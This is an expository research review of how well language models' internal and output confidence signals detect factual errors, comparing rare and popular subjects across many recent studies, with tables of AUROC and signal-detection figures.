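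Lenient marking has the opposite effect. If a program accepts 2% of wrong answers, perhaps because they contain part of the right name, it marks 19 errors as correct alongside the 50 correct answers in the rare band, and the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.78. In the common band it adds only 4 errors to 800 correct answers, so the AUROC barely changes. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a signal that weakens with rarity.

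Adding more questions would not fix either problem. But a rare band has so few correct answers that a person can read every answer the program accepted, along with the rejected answers that had the highest confidence.

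## What the internal signal responds to: recall or truth

A probe can separate right answers from errors without responding to truth. Correct answers usually come from recalling a fact, and many errors come from guessing, so a probe that only detects recall will often separate the two. It will fail on errors that the model also recalls, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. Whether this is a problem for rare facts depends on how models recall facts and which kinds of errors they make about which subjects.

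### How a model recalls a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the hidden state of every token. Cheang and colleagues start from an account that Mor Geva and colleagues gave in 2023 of how this process produces a fact. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", there are three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the hidden states of the subject's tokens with information about Obama.
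2. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on others, carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, and the model writes "Honolulu".

None of the three steps checks whether the answer is correct. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so they can produce the wrong city. If the model has learned almost nothing about the subject, as with Brenda Johnston, attention has little information to carry forward, and the name has little effect on which city the model picks.

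### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that models also represent whether they recognise a subject. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a sum of many directions, with only a few active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. A direction for known subjects responded to "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown subjects responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

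These directions affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that carries a subject's attributes forward, which is the second step of recall. The effects on refusal were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

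A model can recognise a subject without having the right answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models and found that their internal signal gave similar scores to obscure real athletes and invented ones, so it measured familiarity rather than whether the person existed. The models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes even though their hidden activity clearly marked the names as unfamiliar.

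Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), suggests that this familiarity comes from exposure during training. In two models with extra training on Polish text, familiarity scores correlated more strongly with the page views of Polish subjects than in the models they were built from. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Brzezinka also adjusted a single familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B. Moving it one way raised refusals on well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and moving it the other way cut refusals on unknown subjects from 73% to zero. A model that refuses based on familiarity would decline the question about Brenda Johnston but still answer "Chicago" for Obama.

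### Sorting errors by their use of the subject

Cheang and colleagues (October 2025, since revised) tested whether errors that come from recall look like correct answers inside the model. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 a set of 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

For each answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They used the average change for correct answers as the cutoff. They classified errors with a larger change as associated, meaning that the error depended strongly on the subject, and all other errors as unassociated.

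| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. In LLaMA, their hidden states overlapped with those of correct answers, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. By layer 25, the hidden states at the last token of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors, so they pointed in quite different directions for different people. The similarity among unassociated errors was about 0.5, probably because the shared wording of the prompts had more influence than the names. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

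The cutoff makes part of this result unavoidable. By definition, unassociated errors depend on the subject less than the average correct answer does, so any signal that follows this dependence will tend to separate them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attention, and point out that disrupting the hidden states of the subject and of the last token also had a large effect on correct answers and associated errors, and a much smaller effect on unassociated errors.

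The two kinds of error also lie on a continuous scale. Many correct answers depend on the subject less than the average correct answer does, so an error can count as unassociated even though it depends on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer.

### How well signals detect each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. A separate test measured agreement between five samples per question. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

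| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Token probability was useless for detecting associated errors, and even the best probe detected them poorly. Mistral gave similar results, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last-token probe and 0.89 and 0.46 for token probability.

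The study also reports the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers accepted at five thresholds, enough for a rough estimate of the zROC slope. For associated errors, the hit rate rises from 58% to 77% as the false-alarm rate rises from 30% to 57%, giving a slope of about 0.8. For unassociated errors, the hit rate rises from 83% to 96% as the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 16%, giving a slope of nearly 3.

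Such a steep slope suggests that a minority of unassociated errors look much like correct answers. Even a threshold strict enough to reject 17% of correct answers accepts a tenth of the unassociated errors. Some of the accepted errors may have fallen just short of the cutoff for being classed as associated. The slope estimate is rough, because the false-alarm rates span only six percentage points, and it combines subjects of every level of popularity.

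### Training a model to refuse

Refusal tuning trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors and 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before the tuning.

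If each answer the tuned model still gave counts as a hit when correct and a false alarm when wrong, *d'* is 1.45 for unassociated errors and −0.04 for associated ones. The model was therefore no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer. A model trained on associated errors instead did poorly on both kinds, refusing 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

If the first model's refusal rates held across all 12,293 prompts, errors would fall from 71% to 49% of the answers given. Refusal would remove most of the guesses, so associated errors, which internal signals can't easily detect, would rise from 16% to 43% of the errors that remain.

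### Are the hardest errors about popular subjects?

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three bands by monthly page views. For LLaMA-3-8B, the lowest and highest bands were very different:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

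The last column follows from the others. In the lowest band, 1 of every 95 errors is associated, compared with 14 of every 48 in the highest. This suggests that the errors hardest to detect are concentrated on popular subjects. If token probability separated each kind of error equally well in every band, its AUROC would be 0.86 in the lowest band and 0.75 in the highest, so the signal would work better on rare subjects.

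The last row of the AUROC table makes that prediction doubtful. Page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than token probability, even though page views contain no information about the answer. Most correct answers were about popular people and most unassociated errors were about obscure ones, so any measure of familiarity would appear to detect these errors.

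The shares above show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a signal depended only on whether a subject was in the lowest or the highest band, and the two bands were equally large. About 91% of the correct answers would come from the highest band and 73% of the unassociated errors from the lowest, giving an AUROC of 0.82. About 93% of the associated errors would come from the highest band, giving an AUROC of 0.49. The pooling error described in the previous section could therefore produce almost the same contrast as token probability does.

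Associated errors may be hard to detect because they come from recall, or because they concern the same popular people as the correct answers. Comparing errors with correct answers in the same popularity band would help separate these explanations, but Cheang and colleagues did not measure discrimination within bands. The highest band would be a good place to start because it contains more than twice as many unassociated errors as associated ones. If signals still detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones in that band, popularity could not be the main reason associated errors are hard to detect.

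The last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, compared with 0.48 for page views, which is some evidence that hidden states contain more than familiarity. But because of the cutoff, every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a trained probe could get part of that advantage by learning to flag unusually strong dependence.

The study showed that associated errors were much more common among popular subjects, but not that errors about rare subjects are easy to detect. The 0.93 for unassociated errors could be much lower when both the errors and the correct answers concern obscure people.

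### Where the signal comes from for obscure subjects

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that a probe may rely on different information for popular and obscure subjects. They trained probes to detect errors in 12 models on four question sets, then blocked attention from the key words of each question. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Removing the question altogether barely changed the probe's output for answer-anchored cases, so the probe was relying on the answer alone in those cases.

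On PopQA, question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure ones. If a model says that an obscure person was born in Portland, a probe's output might therefore depend on how the model represents the word "Portland" and very little on who the person is. This could still help detect errors if models tend to guess certain cities, but the probe would not be checking the answer against the subject.

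A simpler possible explanation is that blocking the question pushes the probe towards a verdict of "error", which would change its verdict only on answers it had previously rated correct. Most answers about obscure subjects are wrong, so their verdicts would often stay the same, and they would appear answer-anchored whatever information the probe had used.

Luo and colleagues also took questions the model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of a different question. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases. This suggests that for popular subjects the hidden state reflects whether the answer fits the subject, which seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues. But a randomly chosen subject usually has no connection with the answer, and that mismatch is easier to detect than a wrong answer closely linked to the subject, such as Chicago for Obama's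 birthplace.

Treating the two kinds of case separately improved detection. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.89. Combining two specialised probes raised it to 0.92, and adjusting the attention between question and answer raised it to 0.94. These figures also pool subjects of different popularity.

### Evaluating an answer after giving it

Cheang and colleagues' probes read the model's state around the point of recall, but a model might evaluate an answer better after it has finished writing it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer, so a model that always picks its most probable answer has no basis for rejecting it. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates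 the completed answer and can disagree with the choice, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggestion is wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time, so showing users only the confirmed answers would reduce errors from about 25% to 18% of the answers shown.

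The results still support a partly separate evaluation. Among wrong answers, token probability didn't predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74). A probe on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer reached 0.96, even though the model computes that state before it reads the request to check the answer.

The 0.96 measures how well the hidden state predicts the model's own verdict, not how well the model detects errors. When giving that verdict, the model accepts about two thirds of the errors. Stated confidence predicted whether the original answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probability did so with an AUROC of 0.76.

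A test with substituted answers provides stronger evidence that the model evaluates the answer itself. The researchers used GPT-4o to write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma's *d'* was 2.57 when the wrong answer was plausible and 5.08 when it came from an unrelated field, compared with 1.67 for its own answers in the main experiment. Familiarity with the subject can't explain the difference between plausible and unrelated answers, because the questions were the same. But the model was worst at detecting its own errors, which Cacioli also found when comparing them with randomly chosen wrong answers.

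The hidden state after the answer also affects the verdict. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, *d'* fell from 1.17 to 0.09 in a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring only the state at the line break raised it to 0.89. Removing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

The same state contained some information about whether the model could correct itself. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61. Gemma's stated confidence and output probabilities together predicted this no better than chance. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77.

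These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. A model may first recall "Chicago" in the same way as a correct answer, then detect that it fits poorly with a question about birthplaces. Kumaran and colleagues did not sort the errors by association or popularity, so it is unclear whether the later evaluation catches associated errors or mostly rejects guesses. Their questions were also much easier than those in a rare band, where the model might have too little information to evaluate the answer.

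### Facts a model holds but cannot produce

A model may make an unassociated error about a fact it has stored, since models often store rare facts that they can't recall. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that the mix of errors changes with scale. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. In GPT-5.2, more than 70% of failures were failures to recall stored facts. The proportions of errors in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may therefore not apply to the strongest models.

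A model can also recognise an answer that it can't produce. Calderon and colleagues asked, for example, both where Oasis played its first concert and which band first played at that club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when questions followed the order of the source text and 74% when they reversed it. On multiple-choice questions, reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. If a model can recognise answers it fails to recall, checking an answer after writing it could catch errors on some rare facts. But the study did not measure error signals, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than rejecting a wrong one without alternatives.

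What a system should do about a doubtful answer also depends on whether the model has stored the fact but can't recall it, or never stored it. By writing out intermediate reasoning, the models designed to do so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. More reasoning is therefore worth trying when the fact is stored, while a fact that isn't stored usually calls for a search tool. An error signal that distinguished these cases would be more useful than one that only indicated a likely error.

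In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal using words instead of facts. They gave six models definitions and counted a word as a failure if the model never produced it in 21 attempts. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words but could pick out most of these from four options. One model answered "isolationism" all 21 times when the correct word was "unilateralism". When given the first letter, *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

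Across the English failures, the model answered correctly 62% of the time when given the correct first letter, compared with 11% when it tried again without a hint. This does not prove that the model retrieved a stored word, because it could also have searched for any word that fitted both the definition and the letter.

Signals computed from the models, including P(True), a hidden-state probe and the variety of sampled answers, separated failures from successes with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84. The models' stated confidence that they would recognise the word was no better than chance. None of the signals reliably separated words a model could recognise from words it could not, with one partial exception in English.

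These results may not carry over to rare facts. When Xia and colleagues repeated the hint test on 300 items that were not about finding words, it recovered only 2% of the answers. The average failure rate of the other five models also predicted failures better than any probe did, so the probes may have measured how hard a word was instead of anything specific to the model.

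## Error detection measured on common, rare and invented subjects

The popularity of a subject can make a weak error signal look strong, so the most useful experiments test well-known and obscure subjects separately. A few studies come close, but they disagree about how much rarity matters, mostly because they measure different things. Only some of their results concern sensitivity.

### Rare subjects and rare facts

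In the most direct comparison, a probe detected errors almost equally well in biographies of well-known and obscure people. The probe, described in *SpanUQ*, reads a model's hidden states and scores each claim in a text, such as a date. Its AUROC was 0.953 for the well-known people and 0.937 for the obscure ones.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts inconsistency, not error. For each text, the researchers drew 20 more samples from the model and had a language model check which of the text's claims the samples supported or contradicted. A claim counted as uncertain if at least half of the samples that addressed it contradicted it. If a model wrote in every sample that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, that claim would count as certain even if it were false, and the probe would score well by classifying it as certain.

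Consistency is still a fair guide to truth. When five people checked 2,000 of the claims, they judged 5.8% wrong in the group with the least contradiction and 87.6% wrong in the group with the most. The two AUROCs suggest that sensitivity to inconsistency holds up on rare subjects, at least on a balanced test set. But they are only indirect evidence about sensitivity to errors, because they can't show whether repeated errors are more common for obscure people.

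Ni and colleagues found that average token probability was a weaker signal of error on the rarest facts they tested. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They chose a probability threshold on half of the answers and measured how often it correctly sorted the other half into right and wrong. If a model got less than 25% or more than 75% of a set right, they first discarded answers until right and wrong ones were equally common.

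| | Films | Songs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia language editions covering the subject | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Wikipedia articles mentioning the subject and the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Answers that token probability sorted correctly | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The top two rows are medians for the questions ChatGPT got wrong, and the bottom row is an average over several models. Songs and players are equally obscure by the first measure, but far fewer articles link a player to a birthplace than link a song to its performer. Sensitivity may therefore depend more on how rare the fact is than on how rare the subject is.

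Three types of question are too few to establish this. There are also fewer plausible birthplaces than plausible film directors, so lucky guesses may explain part of the lower score for players. ChatGPT seems to have guessed well-known cities, since the median wrong birthplace had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true one. Ni and colleagues also excluded three of their six models from the basketball test because those models were too inaccurate, so the averages cover different models.

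Token probability missed some useful information about how well documented an answer was. A small network given only this probability had an AUROC of 0.840. Adding the number of articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer raised it to 0.877. The count helped least for basketball players, whose facts were the rarest, improving the sorting by only one percentage point.

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts. Without a search tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes the models returned did not exist. How often the models invented a code for a concept was almost unrelated to how common the concept was (correlation −0.04).

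The study recorded no confidence signal, so this result concerns the base rate. It may not reflect rarity in the training text. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, but doctors write "hypertension" rather than its code, so a common condition can have a code that a model has seldom read. Invented codes were a minority of the mistakes. When the researchers marked which phrases to label, Claude Opus 4.6 invented 14% of its codes and gave a real but wrong code for another 41% of the phrases. Rarity could affect the real but wrong codes without changing the reported correlation. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, though this matters more for their comparison of products than for the effect of frequency.

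### Are errors on rare subjects less confident?

A model can make many errors on rare subjects and still abstain well, provided those errors have low confidence. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorted answers by how well five samples agreed and by a confidence score based on token probabilities. On each scale, the cutoff was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This gives four groups, whose initials form the name DECK:

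| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low confidence | Confabulation | Knotted |

Chauhan expected most errors about popular subjects to be entrenched and most errors about rare ones to be confabulations. The test used 499 PopQA questions, of which 45 were about subjects with at least 10,000 monthly page views and 115 were about subjects with 100 or fewer.

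| Model | Entrenched, popular | Entrenched, rare | Confabulation, popular | Confabulation, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87% | 13% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 31% | 16% | 38% |

These shares include correct answers, so the pattern's apparent match with the prediction may reflect only differences in accuracy. Correct answers tend to be consistent and confident, and models give more of them on popular subjects. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 20% of errors fall in the entrenched group, whatever the subject. A model that gets 80% of popular questions and 20% of rare ones right would then have 68% of its popular answers and 32% of its rare answers in that group, with no change in the signal.

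That may not be the whole explanation for GPT-4o. It got 70% of all the questions right, so it probably got more than 20% of the rare ones right. In that case, its gap is larger than this example would predict. Chauhan acknowledges that a stricter test would use only incorrect answers. The samples are also small, so GPT-4o's 67% has a margin of error of about 14 points. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the results on popular and moderately popular subjects were not clearly different.

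The word "low" can also mislead, because each cutoff depends on the data. In Chauhan's worked example for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the confidence cutoff was 0.996, so an answer with 99% confidence counted as low.

Wrong answers about rare facts can have high confidence in absolute terms. In the study by Ni and colleagues, their average token probability was 0.78 for films and songs and 0.74 for players. For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer generally rose with the number of articles linking that answer to the subject. With the popularity of the subject and of the answer held constant, this correlation for ChatGPT was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs. It was close to zero on players, so strong associations don't explain the high confidence of wrong answers about them.

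Chauhan suggests that when GPT-4o or Gemini has little information about a person and must name their occupation, it sometimes defaults to a common answer such as "politician" and repeats it with high confidence. Such an error would depend little on the subject, but it would score much like a recalled fact on a signal based on agreement or token probability. Default answers could also explain why a minority of the unassociated errors in the previous section resembled correct answers.

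Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, also found confident errors about obscure subjects. They asked models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted the errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. On PopQA, such errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views. That range is wide, though, since about two thirds of the questions in Chauhan's PopQA sample were about subjects with between 100 and 10,000 views. The count also depends on both how often a model is wrong and how confident its errors are, so it doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate changes with rarity.

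Huang and colleagues then examined cases where a model was confidently wrong. They ranked every possible first token by probability and found the position of the right answer's first token. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known subjects than PopQA, the median position was 6th for Mistral-7B and 5th for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, it was 42nd and 16th. These positions measure how close the model came to the right answer, not its sensitivity. When a model is confidently wrong about a common fact, the right answer is more often a close alternative. For a rare fact it seldom is, so trying again is less likely to help.

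The two question sets also differ in style, and obscure names may rank lower because they begin with uncommon tokens. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the result, since two people checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real mistakes.

The study's main finding is that training models to follow instructions made confident errors 10 to 35 times more common. Much of this appears to be a shift in criterion. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the false-alarm rate at the 0.95 threshold rose from 0.4% to 4.9%, and the hit rate rose from 11% to 49%. If the two distributions have equal spreads, *d'* went from 1.5 to 1.6, so a higher threshold would remove most of the added errors. For Mistral-7B, *d'* fell from 1.5 to 1.1, which suggests that the signal also weakened.

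These rates are approximate because the paper's tables disagree. The main table gives 4,133 confident correct answers for the tuned Mistral model, but the breakdown by question set lists 8,973. The breakdown therefore can't provide reliable hit and false-alarm rates for PopQA and TriviaQA separately.

### Errors that a model repeats

Default answers and strong associations can both lead a model to make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested how well four signals separated each type of error from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

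| Signal | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails by definition on errors that the model repeats across samples. The other three signals don't use repeated samples, so their decline on these errors is more informative. Even in the hidden states, repeated errors look more like correct answers than other errors do.

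Among Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Scaling can therefore weaken a signal overall even if neither type of error becomes harder to detect. Suppose a small model makes 400 repeated errors and 1,200 that vary, and a larger one makes 400 of each. Given the AUROCs in the table, the overall AUROC for semantic entropy would fall from 0.82 to 0.72.

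Chauhan's results fit this pattern on common trivia. On TriviaQA, the best signal of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B and only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, GPT-4o's best signal reached 0.80. GPT-4o's errors about obscure subjects may vary more and be easier to detect. But PopQA mixes common and rare subjects, so pooling them may inflate this figure.

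Tan and colleagues did not measure how rare their subjects were. In one of their examples, on a common topic, a model names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The answer is magnesium, but many websites make the same mistake. Models also repeat errors on less well-known subjects. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors from PopQA and TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.7, the same wrong answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral and 72% for Qwen.

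Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. The lower figure probably covers only confident answers. Chauhan measured 0.79 for a closely related signal across all of a tuned Llama model's answers on TriviaQA.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five other models, and at most 29% of Qwen's repeated errors were also repeated errors for any one of them. Adding a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for Qwen's repeated errors on TriviaQA from 0.87 to 0.95. This gain may have come from the larger model's ability to answer more of the questions correctly, so it could be smaller on facts that are rare for both models.

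### Questions without answers and concepts that do not exist

Chauhan also tested the models on 500 questions that nobody can answer, and they rarely declined in plain terms. The grading program counted any reply without a phrase such as "I don't know" as a confident fabrication, which included 88% of Gemini's replies, 91% of GPT-4o's and 93% of Llama's. It may therefore have misclassified replies that questioned the premise in other words.

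On these questions, the AUROC of GPT-4o's P(True) was 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA. The two figures measure different things, so the drop does not by itself show a loss of sensitivity. On TriviaQA, the AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. On the unanswerable questions, only declining counts as correct, so it compares refusals with attempted answers. A value of 0.331 means that GPT-4o usually gave its refusals a lower P(True) than its attempted answers, which is unsurprising because "I don't know" is not really a true answer to a question.

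A better test would compare the models' confidence in these fabrications with their confidence in correct answers to ordinary questions, since a deployed system would receive both kinds of question. The high share of fabrications is mainly evidence about the models' criterion for answering, because they answered when they should have declined.

Chauhan also trained probes on Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA and tried them on the unanswerable questions. A probe on the final layer did no better than chance, but one on layer 8, a quarter of the way through the network, had an AUROC of 0.63. The interval, adjusted for the four layers tested, was 0.51 to 0.73. Only 36 of the 500 replies counted as correct. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the reply, so it may also have picked up on the wording of refusals.

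For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 names for concepts that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no match in the Dolma corpus. Any description of such a concept is false, so marking a response only requires checking whether the model declined to give one.

Models accepted invented concepts much more often when asked what they meant than when asked whether they existed. Across six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 33% of replies accepted the concept in the first case and 16% in the second. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 42% and 6% for invented terms. Models can therefore often recognise that a term is unfamiliar and still explain it when a user assumes it exists. This suggests a problem with the criterion more than with the information available to the model.

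Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models were not always more cautious. Some of the most cautious models, including Llama 3.1 8B, also declined more questions about real concepts, so a low rate of invention may partly reflect a strict criterion.

Jung and Gonen then compared invented concepts with real ones, counting a concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and as common if at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the refusal rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare ones and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Models also worded their refusals similarly for invented and rare concepts. This agrees with the finding that obscure and invented athletes had similar scores on the familiarity signal of the Polish Bielik models.

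Despite the correlation, models may still decline at different rates on rare and invented concepts. A model can also answer some questions about rare concepts correctly, while questions about invented concepts have no correct answers and therefore give no hit rate or Type-2 ROC. PhantomBench can help predict how readily a model will talk about something unfamiliar, but not how well its confidence separates right from wrong answers about rare subjects.

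Replies that decline can also be inaccurate. In a sample of 64 such replies, Jung and Gonen found 11 that contained false information about related things.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in their measures of rarity, in what they counted and in the models they tested:

| Study | Measure of rarity | What the result bears on | Largest or newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpanUQ* | Page views | Sensitivity to inconsistency | Qwen3, up to 30 billion parameters |
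| Ni and colleagues | Wikipedia language editions and article counts | Sensitivity, confidence of errors | GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-32B |
| Born and colleagues | Mentions in discharge summaries | Base rate | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 |
| Chauhan | Page views | Base rate and sensitivity together | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Huang and colleagues | Question set and page views | Base rate and criterion | Qwen3-14B |
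| Tan and colleagues | None | Sensitivity | Qwen2.5-72B for error counts, 14 billion parameters or fewer for the signals |
| Jung and Gonen | Mentions in Dolma | Criterion | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

Some of the disagreements disappear once it is clear what each result measures. A probe can predict inconsistency equally well for famous and obscure people even if token probability is worse at detecting errors about rare facts than about common ones. A model can also give more low-confidence answers about rare subjects and still make some very confident errors about them.

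The results also depend on which answers were included. Huang and colleagues selected confident errors, so their results on answer rank apply to the hardest cases. Chauhan's shares cover every answer, so accuracy strongly affects them. Neither selection provides the hit and false-alarm rates needed to compare rarity bands.

It is possible that most errors on rare subjects are easy to detect and a minority are confident defaults that look like correct answers. This inference would fit most of these results. Testing it would require a separate ROC curve for each rarity band, with enough thresholds to see whether the zROC bends.

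The results on sensitivity come mostly from smaller or older models. The studies that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash counted invented codes or refusals and did not measure a graded error signal. The sensitivity results may not hold for newer models, because the balance between guesses and repeated errors changes with scale. A stronger model might know more rare facts but have an error signal that is worse at detecting its remaining errors.

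## Whether models move their criterion when they should

A model can have a signal that separates its correct answers from its errors and still show users too many errors, because it answers even when the signal is weak. That is a failure of criterion. Figures in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* separate it from a failure of sensitivity in three commercial models. The researchers asked each model trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. If "yes" counts as a decision to answer, the published shares imply these rates:

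| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | −1.5 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same sensitivity, but GPT 5.2 said it knew the answer to far more of the questions it got wrong. That doesn't make its criterion worse, because Claude was right on 82% of the questions it said it couldn't answer, and declining those makes sense only if errors are costly.

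### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistics of a large body of text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once among the *N* training examples. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

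$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E_c*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output contain responses to which the model gives more than a small fixed probability. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a *δ* of zero, the floor is about 18%.

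The number of facts a model has seen only once matters because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, which implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in a text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A model that matches its training text will state birthdays for people whose birthdays it has never seen about as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

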